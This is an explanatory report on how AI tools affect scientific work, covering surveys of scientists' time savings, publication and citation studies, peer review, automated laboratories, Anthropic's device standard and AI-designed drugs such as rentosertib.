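The columns are only roughly comparable because sessions vary in length. One question about a hypothesis may take two minutes, while one analysis may take an afternoon. Even so, gathering data makes up less than half as large a share of sessions as it does of working time. Much of data gathering is physical work. If AI did not speed up this 28.6% of the work at all and made everything else instantaneous, the bottleneck formula would limit the acceleration factor for an average project to 3.5.

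Scientists mostly used Claude for what it does well. Tasks in the top fifth of the study's AI capability ratings were about twice as common in chatbot sessions as in scientists' working time, and four times as common in Claude Code. Tasks in the bottom fifth, which include most physical work, hardly appeared. Individuals save the most time by using the tool where it is strongest, so heavy use of AI in a field is weak evidence that the field's hardest problems are getting easier.

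AI also supplies data through specialised models, whose use chatbot records don't capture. A biologist can take a protein's shape from AlphaFold, for example, instead of spending months measuring it in the laboratory. The scientists in Google's survey used specialised models about as much as coding assistants. Codreanu and colleagues found little overlap between the uses of specialised models and language models, with the former used for predictions and simulations and the latter for code and writing.

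The low figures for ideas are compatible with OpenAI's study, in which 68% of scientists used ChatGPT to explore or refine research ideas, because the two studies measure different things. OpenAI counted any scientist who sent at least three messages about ideas during the study. The average participant sent about 320 messages, so a scientist could be counted even if less than 1% of their messages were about ideas. Anthropic's 4.2% is a share of all sessions, and it leaves out ideas that came up while someone was analysing data. In a separate sample from Claude Science, Anthropic's product for researchers, the share was 8%.

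How scientists divide this work with AI may matter more than how often they use it. In about 36% of the messages about ideas, scientists asked ChatGPT to improve an idea they already had, and in 35% they brought it a specific question. They asked it to propose research questions in only 23%. Liao and colleagues found that scientists did this mainly while looking for a direction, and supplied the idea themselves once they were working out a specific question. Hermle and colleagues suggest that some scientists prefer to come up with their own ideas, or have a low opinion of AI's.

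None of this shows what became of the ideas. Liao regards it as an open question how many AI-generated ideas reach the final paper and what effect they have, according to the Chinese news report *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026). Answering it would mean following ideas for years after they first came up in a conversation.

### Time saved and time spent checking

The scientists in Google's survey said AI saved them an average of just under seven hours a week, and that they spent most of that time on more research. OpenAI's participants estimated that the same work at the same quality would have taken them about 1.9 times as long without AI. They estimated the largest gain for coding, which they thought would have taken nearly three times as long.

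These estimates may be compatible, although they look far apart. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing 47 hours' worth of work in 40, an acceleration factor of about 1.2 across all of a scientist's tasks. If OpenAI's 1.9 applies only to tasks done with AI, a scientist who spends eight hours a week on those tasks would save 7.2 hours. If it applied to the whole week, scientists would be saving 36 hours, which is hard to believe.

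Both figures are guesses by people who like AI enough to use it. OpenAI's participants had signed up for a programme that gave them free access. 许 quotes Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville, who doubts the figures because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse at it. METR's results with programmers are a good reason to take his doubts seriously.

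Scientists also have to check AI's output. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Mihai Codreanu, reports that 88% of the scientists who saved time spent more than a tenth of the saved time on checking, and nearly half spent more than a quarter. If the seven hours saved do not already exclude checking time, a scientist who spends a quarter of them checking gains a little over five. The burden was heaviest in the health and life sciences, where a check may require an experiment.

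About 45% of the scientists OpenAI questioned said that having to check or correct answers limited AI's value to them. The message records partly support this. Scientists asked ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its work after about a third of their requests, and did so more often when the request needed more expertise. This probably reflects good judgement, since errors are harder to spot in difficult work. The records don't include checking done outside ChatGPT, such as looking up a reference or running the code again.

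Checking is one reason many scientists now report a backlog of untested hypotheses. In Google's survey, 41% said theirs was growing, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Nearly a quarter, and about a third in the physical sciences and engineering, said they were held up by experiments or data collection.

A backlog can help a laboratory by letting it choose the best ideas to test. The benefit depends on the quality of the ideas, which the survey did not examine. Codreanu suspects that many are worth considering and hopes AI can help rank them by feasibility, novelty and value. The survey also has no figure from before AI to compare with the 41%, and productive laboratories have always had more ideas than they could test.

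About 98% of the scientists in OpenAI's survey expected AI to speed up discovery, but the question was hypothetical. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026), they imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. About half thought AI would bring it forward by three to six years, an acceleration factor of 1.4 to 2.5 for that discovery. This is a forecast by interested experts and doesn't measure whether discoveries have sped up so far.

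### Do scientists who use AI publish more?

Publication records show scientists' output without relying on their own impressions of their speed. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in Nature in January 2026) analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers that used AI as a research method from their titles and abstracts. Experts labelled a sample by hand, and their labels mostly matched the model's. The model identified 310,957 such papers, or 0.75% of the total.

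Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Among scientists who started in junior roles, those who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead a project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

These results are mostly about older kinds of AI. Common methods include support vector machines, which sort data into classes, and neural networks that recognise patterns in images. Chatbots arrived only near the end of the period, and a scientist who used ChatGPT to write up an ordinary experiment would not count as an AI user unless the paper's title or abstract mentioned AI as part of the research. The findings are therefore weaker evidence about scientists who use chatbots today.

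A factor of three is also much too large to be the effect of a method alone. Scientists who took up machine learning early probably had better computers, more data and colleagues who could program. And if a single AI paper is enough to count someone as a user, prolific scientists will be overrepresented among the users even if AI didn't help them. If AI turned up in 0.75% of papers at random, a scientist with 10 papers would have a 7% chance of having used it at least once, and one with 30 papers would have a 20% chance.

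Hao and colleagues tried to allow for such differences. The gap remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, and when they looked only at researchers who had published steadily for years. They conclude that AI itself contributes to the advantage. That may well be true, but matching scientists on their early careers doesn't account for what happens later. For example, a large grant in a researcher's tenth year could allow her to hire a machine-learning specialist and also write more papers, even if AI did not raise her output.

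Teams that used AI had 1.33 fewer people on average than teams that didn't, and most of the difference was in junior scientists. Teams without AI averaged 2.89 scientists who had not yet led a project, compared with 1.99 on teams with AI. AI might be doing work that used to train newcomers, which would be a serious problem if it later reduced the supply of experienced scientists. But the difference might also reflect the type of research, since a study that applies machine learning to existing data needs fewer people than one that collects rock samples, even if AI doesn't replace anyone's work.

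### Language models and the flood of manuscripts

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, look at the newer kind of AI and use a better comparison. They collected about 2.1 million papers posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, three websites where researchers post papers before a journal has reviewed them.

Few authors say whether they used a language model, so Kusumegi and colleagues inferred it from the words in their abstracts. They took abstracts from before 2023, which people had almost certainly written themselves, had GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, rewrite them, and compared how often each word occurred in the two sets. If the word frequencies in a later abstract are closer to those in the rewritten set, a language model probably helped write it. The researchers counted an author as a user from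 the month the author first posted such a paper.

The team then compared the change in each author's output after that month with the change among similar authors who showed no signs of using AI. Using each author's earlier record as the baseline accounts for lasting differences in talent and ambition, which Hao and colleagues could only partly remove. Kusumegi and colleagues also left out papers from the core fields of AI research, where output was growing fast anyway.

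| Website | Main subjects | Increase in papers, all users | Increase for users with Asian names at institutions in Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | physics, mathematics, computer science | 36.2% | 43.0% |
| bioRxiv | biology | 52.9% | 89.3% |
| SSRN | social sciences, law, humanities | 59.8% | 88.9% |

For researchers with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries, the increase ranged from 23.7% on arXiv to 46.2% on SSRN. Names are a crude guide to someone's first language, but we would expect this pattern if language models save people effort when writing in English. The pattern is harder to explain by ambitious people both adopting AI and writing more, unless that tendency is stronger in Asia. This makes it more likely that language models caused at least part of the increase.

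Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI makes researchers more productive. One difficulty is that they can only count an author as starting to use AI in a month when she posts a paper, and someone entering a productive period posts more papers that might trigger the detector of AI-written text. A postdoctoral researcher who finishes three long projects in a year, and happens to polish the abstracts with ChatGPT, would look as though ChatGPT had made her more productive.

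Anthropic's trial didn't have this problem, and its best estimate was only 3.5% more papers. Most participants already had chatbots, so the comparison isn't fair, but the result is still a reason to suspect that the true effect is below 36%.

In Anthropic's early-2026 survey, researchers with coding agents posted many more working papers than their peers but did not submit more papers to journals. Either they had not yet submitted the additional papers, or AI helps less with the final stages of a paper.

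### Polished prose and peer review

Journal editors and reviewers have long treated good writing as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi and colleagues tested whether it still is. They scored the complexity of each abstract by the length of its sentences and words, then checked whether the paper had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among papers with signs of AI.

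The team found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The most natural explanation is that weak papers used to be recognizable by their style, but language models can now make them read like strong ones.

The detector may exaggerate this. It almost certainly misses authors who use a language model and then edit the text heavily, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. The papers it catches would then come disproportionately from people who left the text as it was, and they may also be less careful in the rest of their research. If so, the warning about polished prose applies mainly to those authors, not to everyone who writes with AI. An editor would still have trouble telling whether a well-written manuscript came from one of them.

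Most referees are researchers who review without pay, alongside their other work. If researchers write 50% more papers, they also have to review 50% more, without one of the shortcuts they used to rely on. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will fall back on an author's reputation and university. That would hurt little-known researchers who write in a second language, who seem to have benefited most from language models.

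Some referees use AI themselves. More than a quarter of the scientists in OpenAI's study used ChatGPT to assess manuscripts, though some of these may have been their own. The scientific integrity consultant Elisabeth Bik told reporters that many journals restrict or forbid its use in peer review. Kusumegi and colleagues think AI reviewers could be useful for flagging inconsistent methods and checking claims, but they are unsure whether this would help referees focus on substance or create new problems.

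arXiv has tried penalties. R&D World reports that authors now face a one-year ban if a submission contains invented references or other clear signs that nobody checked the AI's output. This should deter the careless, but it does nothing about a correct, readable and unimportant paper. Many researchers seem to expect more of those. In Anthropic's survey, 70% were more optimistic about AI's effect on how many publishable papers people write than about its effect on social science as a whole.

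### Are research topics getting narrower?

Bik also worries that scientists who ask AI for ideas will crowd into the same fashionable topics. Hao and colleagues have the best-known evidence for something like this. They used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together, then measured how wide an area equal-sized samples of AI papers and other papers covered. The area was typically 4.63% narrower for the AI papers. AI papers covered a narrower area in all six sciences studied and in more than 70% of about 200 smaller fields.

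Hao and colleagues think this happens because AI needs a lot of data, which draws scientists who use it to topics where data are plentiful. A topic's funding and earlier impact had almost no connection with how much researchers used AI to study it. AI papers also led to 22% less engagement among the scientists who followed up on them. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that AI is automating established fields more than it is opening new ones.

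The study compares AI papers with other papers. AI papers are under 1% of the total, so they could hardly have made science as a whole 5% narrower, as news stories often claim. The method might also overstate the difference. Papers that use neural networks share a good deal of vocabulary about them, so two papers may look similar even if one is about glaciers and the other about tumours. But if AI papers do cover a narrower range and their share keeps rising, the effect on science as a whole will grow.

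Language models, however, seem to broaden what scientists read. Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its search engine Bing in February 2023, and Kusumegi and colleagues compared the arXiv papers people reached through Bing with those they reached through Google. Bing's users opened books 26.3% more often than they otherwise would have, and they found newer and less-cited work. Authors who started using language models also cited a slightly wider range of sources, with more books and more recent papers.

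In Google's survey, most scientists said that AI had given them more insights from other disciplines and had made research agendas in their field broader and more ambitious, but about half said that it encouraged safer projects in their own work. These answers can all be true, since a chemist may read more widely thanks to AI and still pick the project that AI makes easiest because she needs results before her grant runs out. It can take a decade to see whether a field has neglected something important, much longer than the months it takes for reading habits to change.

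### AlphaFold as a test case

All these comparisons are less reliable because scientists choose when to adopt AI. AlphaFold offers a way around this problem because DeepMind put predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins online for free in 2021 and 2022, whether or not anyone had asked for them. Codreanu and colleagues point to several recent studies of AlphaFold's effects on science, including Hill and Stein (2026) and Gans and Mohnen (2026).

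Researchers can estimate the effect of AlphaFold's release by comparing two groups of proteins. Biologists had already worked out the shapes of some proteins by experiment, so AlphaFold's predictions added little there. For most of the others, the prediction was the first detailed picture anyone had. If research on the two groups had been growing at the same rate before the release, and research on the second group then grew faster, AlphaFold would be a likely cause. Because the comparison is between proteins rather than biologists, it would not matter if some biologists were more ambitious than others.

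Such a comparison can still mislead if biologists switch from studying one group of proteins to the other. Suppose they publish 1,000 papers a year on each group, and AlphaFold leads them to shift 100 papers from the known proteins to the newly predicted ones. The second group now has 1,100 papers and the first has 900, a lead of 22%, although biologists are publishing no more than before. The switch might still be valuable, since neglected proteins may include good drug targets. But to find out whether AlphaFold sped up biology as a whole, an economist would also have to compare total output with what it would have been without AlphaFold, which can't be observed.

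## Why do gains shrink between an idea and a tested result?

AlphaFold gave biologists far more predicted protein shapes than they could study in the lab. Language models are now having a similar effect with hypotheses, and many scientists in Google's survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to generate while most tests remain slow and expensive. By the bottleneck formula, slow tests limit the gain for the whole project, and their speed depends on the kind of idea being tested.

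### How long does a test take?

The times and costs below are rough, and an easy case can be ten times quicker or cheaper than a hard one.

| Test | Typical time | Typical cost | What a pass tells you |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer check of a formal proof | seconds to minutes | under a dollar | the theorem, as stated, is true |
| Trial run of a program | seconds to hours | cents to hundreds of dollars | it works on those inputs |
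| Chemical synthesis | days to weeks | hundreds to thousands of dollars | the compound can exist and is pure |
| Cell experiment | one to several weeks | hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | it has an effect in a dish |
| Animal study | two months to a year | tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | it has an effect in that species |

A proof checker needs only a computer, but a chemist has to order ingredients, run the reaction, purify the product and confirm that it is the intended compound. Many human cells divide only about once a day in a dish, so a biologist may wait a week to grow enough of them to test a drug, then several more days to see an effect. An animal study needs ethical approval, animals of the right age and type, and time for them to get better or worse.

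The slower tests are also less conclusive. Suppose one drug idea in ten is right, and a cell test passes 80% of the right ideas and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 ideas, 8 right ones and 18 wrong ones will pass, so an idea that passes has only a 31% chance of being right. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts such slow, costly and partly informative tests with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing.

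A recent test of protein design shows how much a gain can shrink between an idea and a tested result. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes how Claude, working in sessions of one or two days, designed small proteins to bind to 15 targets. Specialists have usually needed weeks or months for each target. Two outside companies then made and tested the proteins, which still takes weeks. If design and testing each used to take four weeks, cutting design to two days makes that step 14 times faster but the whole project only 1.9 times faster.

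Some laboratory delays come from waiting rather than work. Anthropic gave Claude raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check a compound's identity and purity. Claude returned its analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, compared with 96.33% in the laboratory's analysis. The laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. The laboratory recorded only about two minutes of hands-on processing for each spectrum from the first instrument, so analysis can't have taken up most of the four days. An AI system that is always available can remove this kind of delay even if it works no faster than a chemist.

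### When ideas outnumber tests

Suppose a laboratory can test 10 ideas a month and its scientists propose 12. An AI system then raises the number of proposals to 60. The table shows what happens if the laboratory starts with no backlog and tests ideas in the order they arrive.

| Time | Backlog with 12 ideas a month | Wait for a new idea | Backlog with 60 ideas a month | Wait for a new idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
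| 1 month | 2 | 6 days | 50 | 5 months |
| 6 months | 12 | 1.2 months | 300 | 2.5 years |
| 1 year | 24 | 2.4 months | 600 | 5 years |
| 2 years | 48 | 4.8 months | 1,200 | 10 years |

Either way, the laboratory tests 120 ideas a year. Nobody would keep a ten-year queue, so the scientists would have to drop most of the ideas without testing them.

Waits can grow even when the laboratory is able to keep up. If it runs one test at a time, ideas arrive at random and the tests vary in length, then a standard formula from queueing theory gives the average time from proposal to result, in months:

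average time = 1 / (tests possible per month − ideas proposed per month)

If a laboratory can run 10 tests a month and receives 5 proposals a month, each result takes about six days. With 9 proposals, it takes a month. An AI system that raised proposals from 5 to 9 would nearly double the laboratory's output, but each result would take five times as long to arrive.

Extra ideas are more useful if scientists can tell which are better. Suppose one idea in ten would work, and the scientists have a screen, perhaps a computer model, that passes 60% of the good ideas and 20% of the bad ones. They first test the ideas that pass, then fill any remaining test slots at random from the rest.

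| How the laboratory chooses its 10 tests | Successes a month from 12 ideas | Successes a month from 60 ideas |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| With the imperfect screen | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| With a perfect screen | 1.2 | 6.0 |

Extra ideas add no successes without a screen to choose which ones to test, and a screen alone adds few. Using both multiplies the number of successes by two and a half, with no more tests than before. This assumes that the extra ideas are as good as the original ones. If only one in 20 of the 48 extra ideas would work, choosing at random would produce 0.6 successes a month, fewer than without AI, while the imperfect screen would still produce 1.6.

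Anthropic's protein experiment suggests that better selection is possible. Claude ran specialised models to generate and rank candidates, and 354 of the 1,320 proteins it submitted (27%) bound to their targets. Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10 to 15%, at which getting as many would take about 2,400 to 3,500 designs. Most of the targets were common benchmarks with a lot of published research, so less familiar proteins may be harder. Success ranged from 90% for one target to none of the 90 designs for another, a bacterial protein whose smooth surface gives the designed proteins little to hold on to.

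### Inside an automated laboratory

The other option is to run more tests. In an automated laboratory, software first chooses an experiment, often by predicting the result of each possible recipe and estimating how uncertain each prediction is. Suppose the software predicts that material A will score 50, give or take 2, and material B will score 45, give or take 10. One simple rule adds the uncertainty to the prediction, which gives 52 for A and 55 for B. The software therefore tests B, because B could score much higher than predicted and testing it would provide more information.

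A scheduling program turns the recipe into commands for the machines. A liquid handler measures tiny volumes into a plastic plate with 96 or 384 wells. A robotic arm carries the plate to an incubator and then to a reader, which might measure how brightly each well glows. The readings go back to the software, which updates its predictions and picks the next set of recipes. Some laboratories automate only part of this cycle. At Adaptyv, one of the two companies that tested Claude's proteins, robots run the experiments, but the customers decide what to test. People and AI agents can send in protein sequences online.

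Automated laboratories can be very productive when the experiments are small, similar and done in liquid. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had cut the cost of making a test protein by 40% by having GPT-5 design experiments for Ginkgo's robots, which tried more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds. Few experiments are that easy to repeat. James Zou, a Stanford scientist interviewed for *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, says that automation mostly works for some chemistry experiments and becomes much harder with animals. He also says that existing automated laboratories can be too expensive for many researchers. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of them, and Google DeepMind recommends sharing such facilities because few institutions could afford their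 own.

### Connecting Claude to the equipment

Setting up lab machines is slow because instruments from different manufacturers usually can't exchange data or instructions. In *Anthropic wants Claude to run life sciences R&D* (Buntz, 2026), Arco Bast of the Janelia Research Campus, an American biology institute, says that linking the devices for a complicated experiment takes weeks. One microscope setup at Janelia used seven programs. Linking every pair of them could take 21 custom connections, while a shared standard would need seven.

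In August 2026 Anthropic gave a first group of laboratories and manufacturers an early version of such a standard, the Model Hardware Standard, which it began developing with Janelia. Each device gets a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" or "set temperature" into the device's language. Users add plain-language notes about facts that aren't in the code, such as the weight of a robotic arm. The driver then produces a file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent may change and which safety limits apply.

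An agent can control a machine by sending commands one at a time or by writing a script that runs without it. A script is necessary when the machine has to react faster than a language model can reason. In one test, Claude moved a laser slightly, watched the beam through a camera, and repeated this until it could predict the effect of each move. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command.

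Anthropic says the standard cuts the work of connecting devices from weeks or months to hours or minutes. At Carnegie Mellon University, it helped researchers run experiments on how a substance's effect varies with its dose about three times faster. Anthropic does not say which steps became faster, and the total time saved depends on that. If robots and people spend six hours handling the samples and the cells then need 72 hours to respond, tripling the handling speed saves only four of the 78 hours. The laboratory could still start more experiments while it waits.

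The most precise reliability figure comes from the quantum computing company QuEra. Its lasers must stay at an exact frequency, and when they drift, a controller that an AI agent developed restores them without human help 99.3% of the time. That rate is high for one operation, but long experiments have many steps. If a robot had to complete 100 steps, each with an independent 99.3% chance of success, it would finish the sequence without help only about half the time.

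When an agent does need help, it may misdiagnose the problem. At the drug company Genentech, Claude ran a routine test of protein concentration and mistook errors caused by foam in the samples for a software bug. Buntz reports that its first response produced more foam. Genentech's scientists had to explain that the problem was physical. The standard also doesn't work with instruments that lack a programming interface, though Anthropic is working with manufacturers to add one.

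Anthropic also has its own laboratory. Its head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, confirmed this to Reuters in September 2026, in a report Geo News published as *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026). He said the company does some experiments itself and gives others to outside partners, and that using AI to automate laboratory work is still in its "very early innings". People do all the work in the laboratory, according to a company post quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026).

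Its first published result shows that AI can find a promising system well before experiments establish what it does. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026) reports that Claude agents identified 3,500 candidate systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and narrowed them to 20 for further study. One was an enzyme system with repeated DNA sequences like those of CRISPR. But Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) acknowledges that nobody yet knows what the system does, and that finding out will take more experiments.

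A University of Copenhagen scientist also disputes that Claude found the system independently. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the finding matched the team's work. In November the laboratory followed with the first three-dimensional structure of a vault particle from prokaryotes, simple organisms such as bacteria. Anthropic's *Investigating vault particles with Claude* (2026) credits Claude with helping to find, isolate and map the particle.

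### What the AI system doesn't know

Better selection depends on data, and much of the useful data is private or was never collected. Drug companies have reason to keep their measurements from competitors, and privacy rules restrict the use of patient records. AI can help with data that are hard to read, but it can't recover a measurement that nobody made or that a company won't release. In Anthropic's chemistry test, one of the instrument files had an undocumented format, which Claude decoded by itself. It confirmed that it had read the file correctly by reproducing the instrument's recorded totals for all 2,664 scans.

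Failed experiments are a particularly large gap because scientists seldom publish them. If 20 laboratories try a reaction and only the two that succeed write it up, a model trained on the literature will have data on two successes and no failures, and may recommend the reaction to another laboratory. In *Machine-learning-assisted materials discovery using failed experiments* (2016), Paul Raccuglia and colleagues showed that failures are useful training data. They trained a model on a laboratory's old notebooks, including the failed experiments, and its recipes for new crystals worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for recipes that chemists chose.

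Other knowledge never reaches a notebook. An experienced biologist may know from a slight change in colour that her cells are about to die, but struggle to put this into words. Google DeepMind's researchers hope to pass on some of this craft through "skills", text files containing instructions for an agent. Some evidence suggests this works. Anthropic's *How scientists are using Claude to accelerate research and discovery* (2026) describes an agent that did well at diagnosing rare diseases after its developers interviewed an expert and wrote down the method step by step. However, diagnosis is mostly reasoning, which is easier to write down than a hand movement. For physical skills, video may be better. Buntz (2026), in *Pistoia Alliance on why 69% of life sciences firms can’t measure AI’s impact*, describes a system from the Max Planck Institute of Biochemistry that turns recordings of researchers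 into written procedures and detects when someone leaves out a step.

AI also makes mistakes that only an expert would catch. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind's interviewers that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole report. If only a senior scientist can spot it, her reading time becomes another bottleneck. Models do catch some of their own errors. In the chemistry test, Claude first reported that four peaks had disappeared from a spectrum, then checked and found that only two had. Drug companies reduce the burden of checking by having AI write code to convert instrument data, rather than convert the data itself. They can test the code once and then rely on it to treat every file the same way.

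### What life-science professionals report

A poll from April 2026 suggests that these obstacles matter in industry. The Pistoia Alliance, a life-science non-profit, asked people at its London conference which teams were getting the most from AI. Of those who responded, 54% chose the teams that write regulatory submissions and reports, 21% chose research analysis, 13% chose the automation of workflows and experiments, and only 1% chose the wet lab (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *New Pistoia Alliance survey shows just 1% of professionals report AI’s value*).

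News reports were probably wrong to take this to mean that only 1% of professionals see any value in AI in the wet lab. The published answers add up to less than 100%, so respondents apparently had to choose one area. Someone who found AI useful in the laboratory but even more useful for paperwork would count towards the 54%. The event had about 300 attendees, so 1% is at most about three people. 69% said their organisations had no way to measure AI's effect on costs or timelines, so many of the answers were impressions.

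Still, the wording can't explain all of the gap between 54% and 1%. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance told Buntz that the largest gains come from searching and writing reports, which language models are good at, and that laboratory scientists are reluctant to hand over control. When the poll asked what companies should prioritise, 59% said the quality and accessibility of data. In a more encouraging example from Rock-Torcivia, GPT-5 helped the start-up Red Queen Bio improve molecular cloning, a way of copying DNA in living cells. The scientists got 79 times as many correct copies from a given amount of DNA, though this doesn't mean that their research went 79 times faster.

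### Could simulation, shared instructions and robots remove the obstacles?

Optimists expect all of these obstacles to shrink. Simulation could replace many experiments, agents could share instructions, and robots could run the remaining tests. Each would help, but some would help more than others.

A simulation can serve as the screen in the earlier example, and it may eventually be good enough to make some tests unnecessary. But the laboratory first has to find out how often the simulation is right. Confirming that it is right about 95% of the time, plus or minus five percentage points, takes roughly 73 real tests, or about seven months at 10 tests a month. That effort is worthwhile if the simulation then works for thousands of similar materials. It is less worthwhile in biology, where a model that works for one type of cell may fail for another, and where Hall reports that the data needed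 to build such models are hard to obtain.

Shared instructions are very easy to copy. After the trouble at Genentech, someone could add a note about foam, and every other agent with access to it could follow it. This should prevent many routine mistakes, since most laboratories make the same ones. It won't help with problems that nobody has recognised yet, which are common in research on something new.

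Robots increase the number of tests directly. If the laboratory with 60 ideas a month tripled its capacity to 30 tests, it would get 3.0 successes a month by choosing at random and 4.4 with the imperfect screen. It would need six times its original capacity to test every idea. Robots help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Ten rounds of a five-week cell experiment take almost a year because adding robots doesn't make the cells grow faster. The laboratory could try more variations in each round, and an AI system that learned enough from them might need five rounds instead of ten.

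## Has AI shortened the development of drugs and materials?

Robots and better screening can speed up early tests, but a drug must then work in people and a new material must work in a device. Companies have used AI in enough drug and materials projects to allow a first comparison of the time saved early on with the time the whole project took.

### Where the years go in a drug project

A drug project usually starts with a target, a molecule in the body (most often a protein) that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then alter it until it is potent, stable and easy for the body to absorb. They nominate the best version as a preclinical candidate. The candidate then goes through safety studies in animals, three phases of trials in people, and a review by a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

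According to *Diffusion Models at the Drug Discovery Frontier*, a review article, drug development typically takes 10 to 15 years, the clinical part takes a median of 8.3 years, and about 7.9% of the drugs that enter phase 1 are approved. The table combines the FDA's phase lengths, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*, with pass rates from *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), a study by the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group.

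| Stage | Purpose | Typical length | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | find a target and design a compound | 2.5 to 4 years | varies |
| Animal studies | check safety before human trials | about a year | varies |
| Phase 1 | safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | several months | 52% |
| Phase 2 | signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients | several months to 2 years | 29% |
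| Phase 3 | benefit and safety in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 58% |
| Review | the regulator weighs the evidence | about a year | 91% |

The three phases add up to less than 8.3 years because that figure also includes the time companies need to plan trials, recruit patients, analyse results and raise money.

Suppose a drug takes 14 years to develop: 4 for discovery, 1 for animal studies, 8 for trials and 1 for review. If AI halves the time for discovery and changes nothing else, development takes 12 years. Discovery is twice as fast, but the whole project is only 1.17 times as fast. Even if discovery were instant, the other stages would still take 10 years, so the project would be 1.4 times as fast.

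Fewer failures would not bring any one drug to patients sooner, but would produce more drugs from the same number of candidates.

| Case | Years to approval | Approved drugs per 100 entering phase 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 14 | 7.9 |
| Discovery takes half as long | 12 | 7.9 |
| Also, 85% pass phase 1 | 12 | 12.9 |
| Also, 50% pass phase 2 | 12 | 22.3 |

In the last row, each candidate is 2.8 times as likely to succeed, but the cost of each approved drug would fall by a smaller factor because the company would still need 1.9 phase 3 trials per approval, and those are the most expensive. It would need about 4.5 phase 1 trials instead of 12.7, and 3.8 phase 2 trials instead of 6.6. Estimates of the average cost of a new drug range from $879 million to $2.6 billion, and ProMarket, an economics publication, argues that trials and the failures within them account for most of that cost.

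### Rentosertib, from target to phase 3

The best-documented AI drug is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico's software ranked a protein called TNIK first among possible targets, and a generative model then designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, the company's paper, reports that going from target to preclinical candidate took about 18 months. A first trial in 78 healthy volunteers found the drug safe enough to continue testing.

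Insilico Medicine says its 22 candidates from 2021 to 2024 took 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual 2.5 to 4 years, and that its chemists made only about 60 to 200 molecules for each. The company itself decides when a molecule is good enough to nominate, so these figures would be more convincing if an outsider had compared its candidates with other companies'.

The phase 2a trial, published in Nature Medicine in June 2025, gave 71 patients in China either a placebo or one of three doses of the drug for 12 weeks. It mainly tested safety but also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath, which falls as the lungs scar. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports the results.

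| Group | Patients | Patients with serious adverse events |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 17 | 3 |
| 30 mg once a day | 18 | 2 |
| 30 mg twice a day | 18 | 4 |
| 60 mg once a day | 18 | 7 |

Patients on 60 mg once a day gained an average of 98.4 ml (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 185.9), while those on placebo lost 20.3 ml (from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6). The result is promising because existing drugs for the disease only slow the decline. But the difference between the groups, about 119 ml, has a range of about −10 to 250 by a rough calculation from the two intervals, so chance could still explain it.

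Serious adverse events were most common at the dose that helped most, occurring in 7 of 18 patients. The drug did not necessarily cause them all, and some occurred on placebo too, but Insilico's description of such events as "rare" is hard to accept for that group. Patients most often stopped treatment because of liver toxicity or diarrhoea.

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced the first dose in a phase 3 trial. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) describes a conventional design in which 320 patients take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks. The company expects to enrol the last patient by November 2028, have first results by December 2029 and win approval by September 2030.

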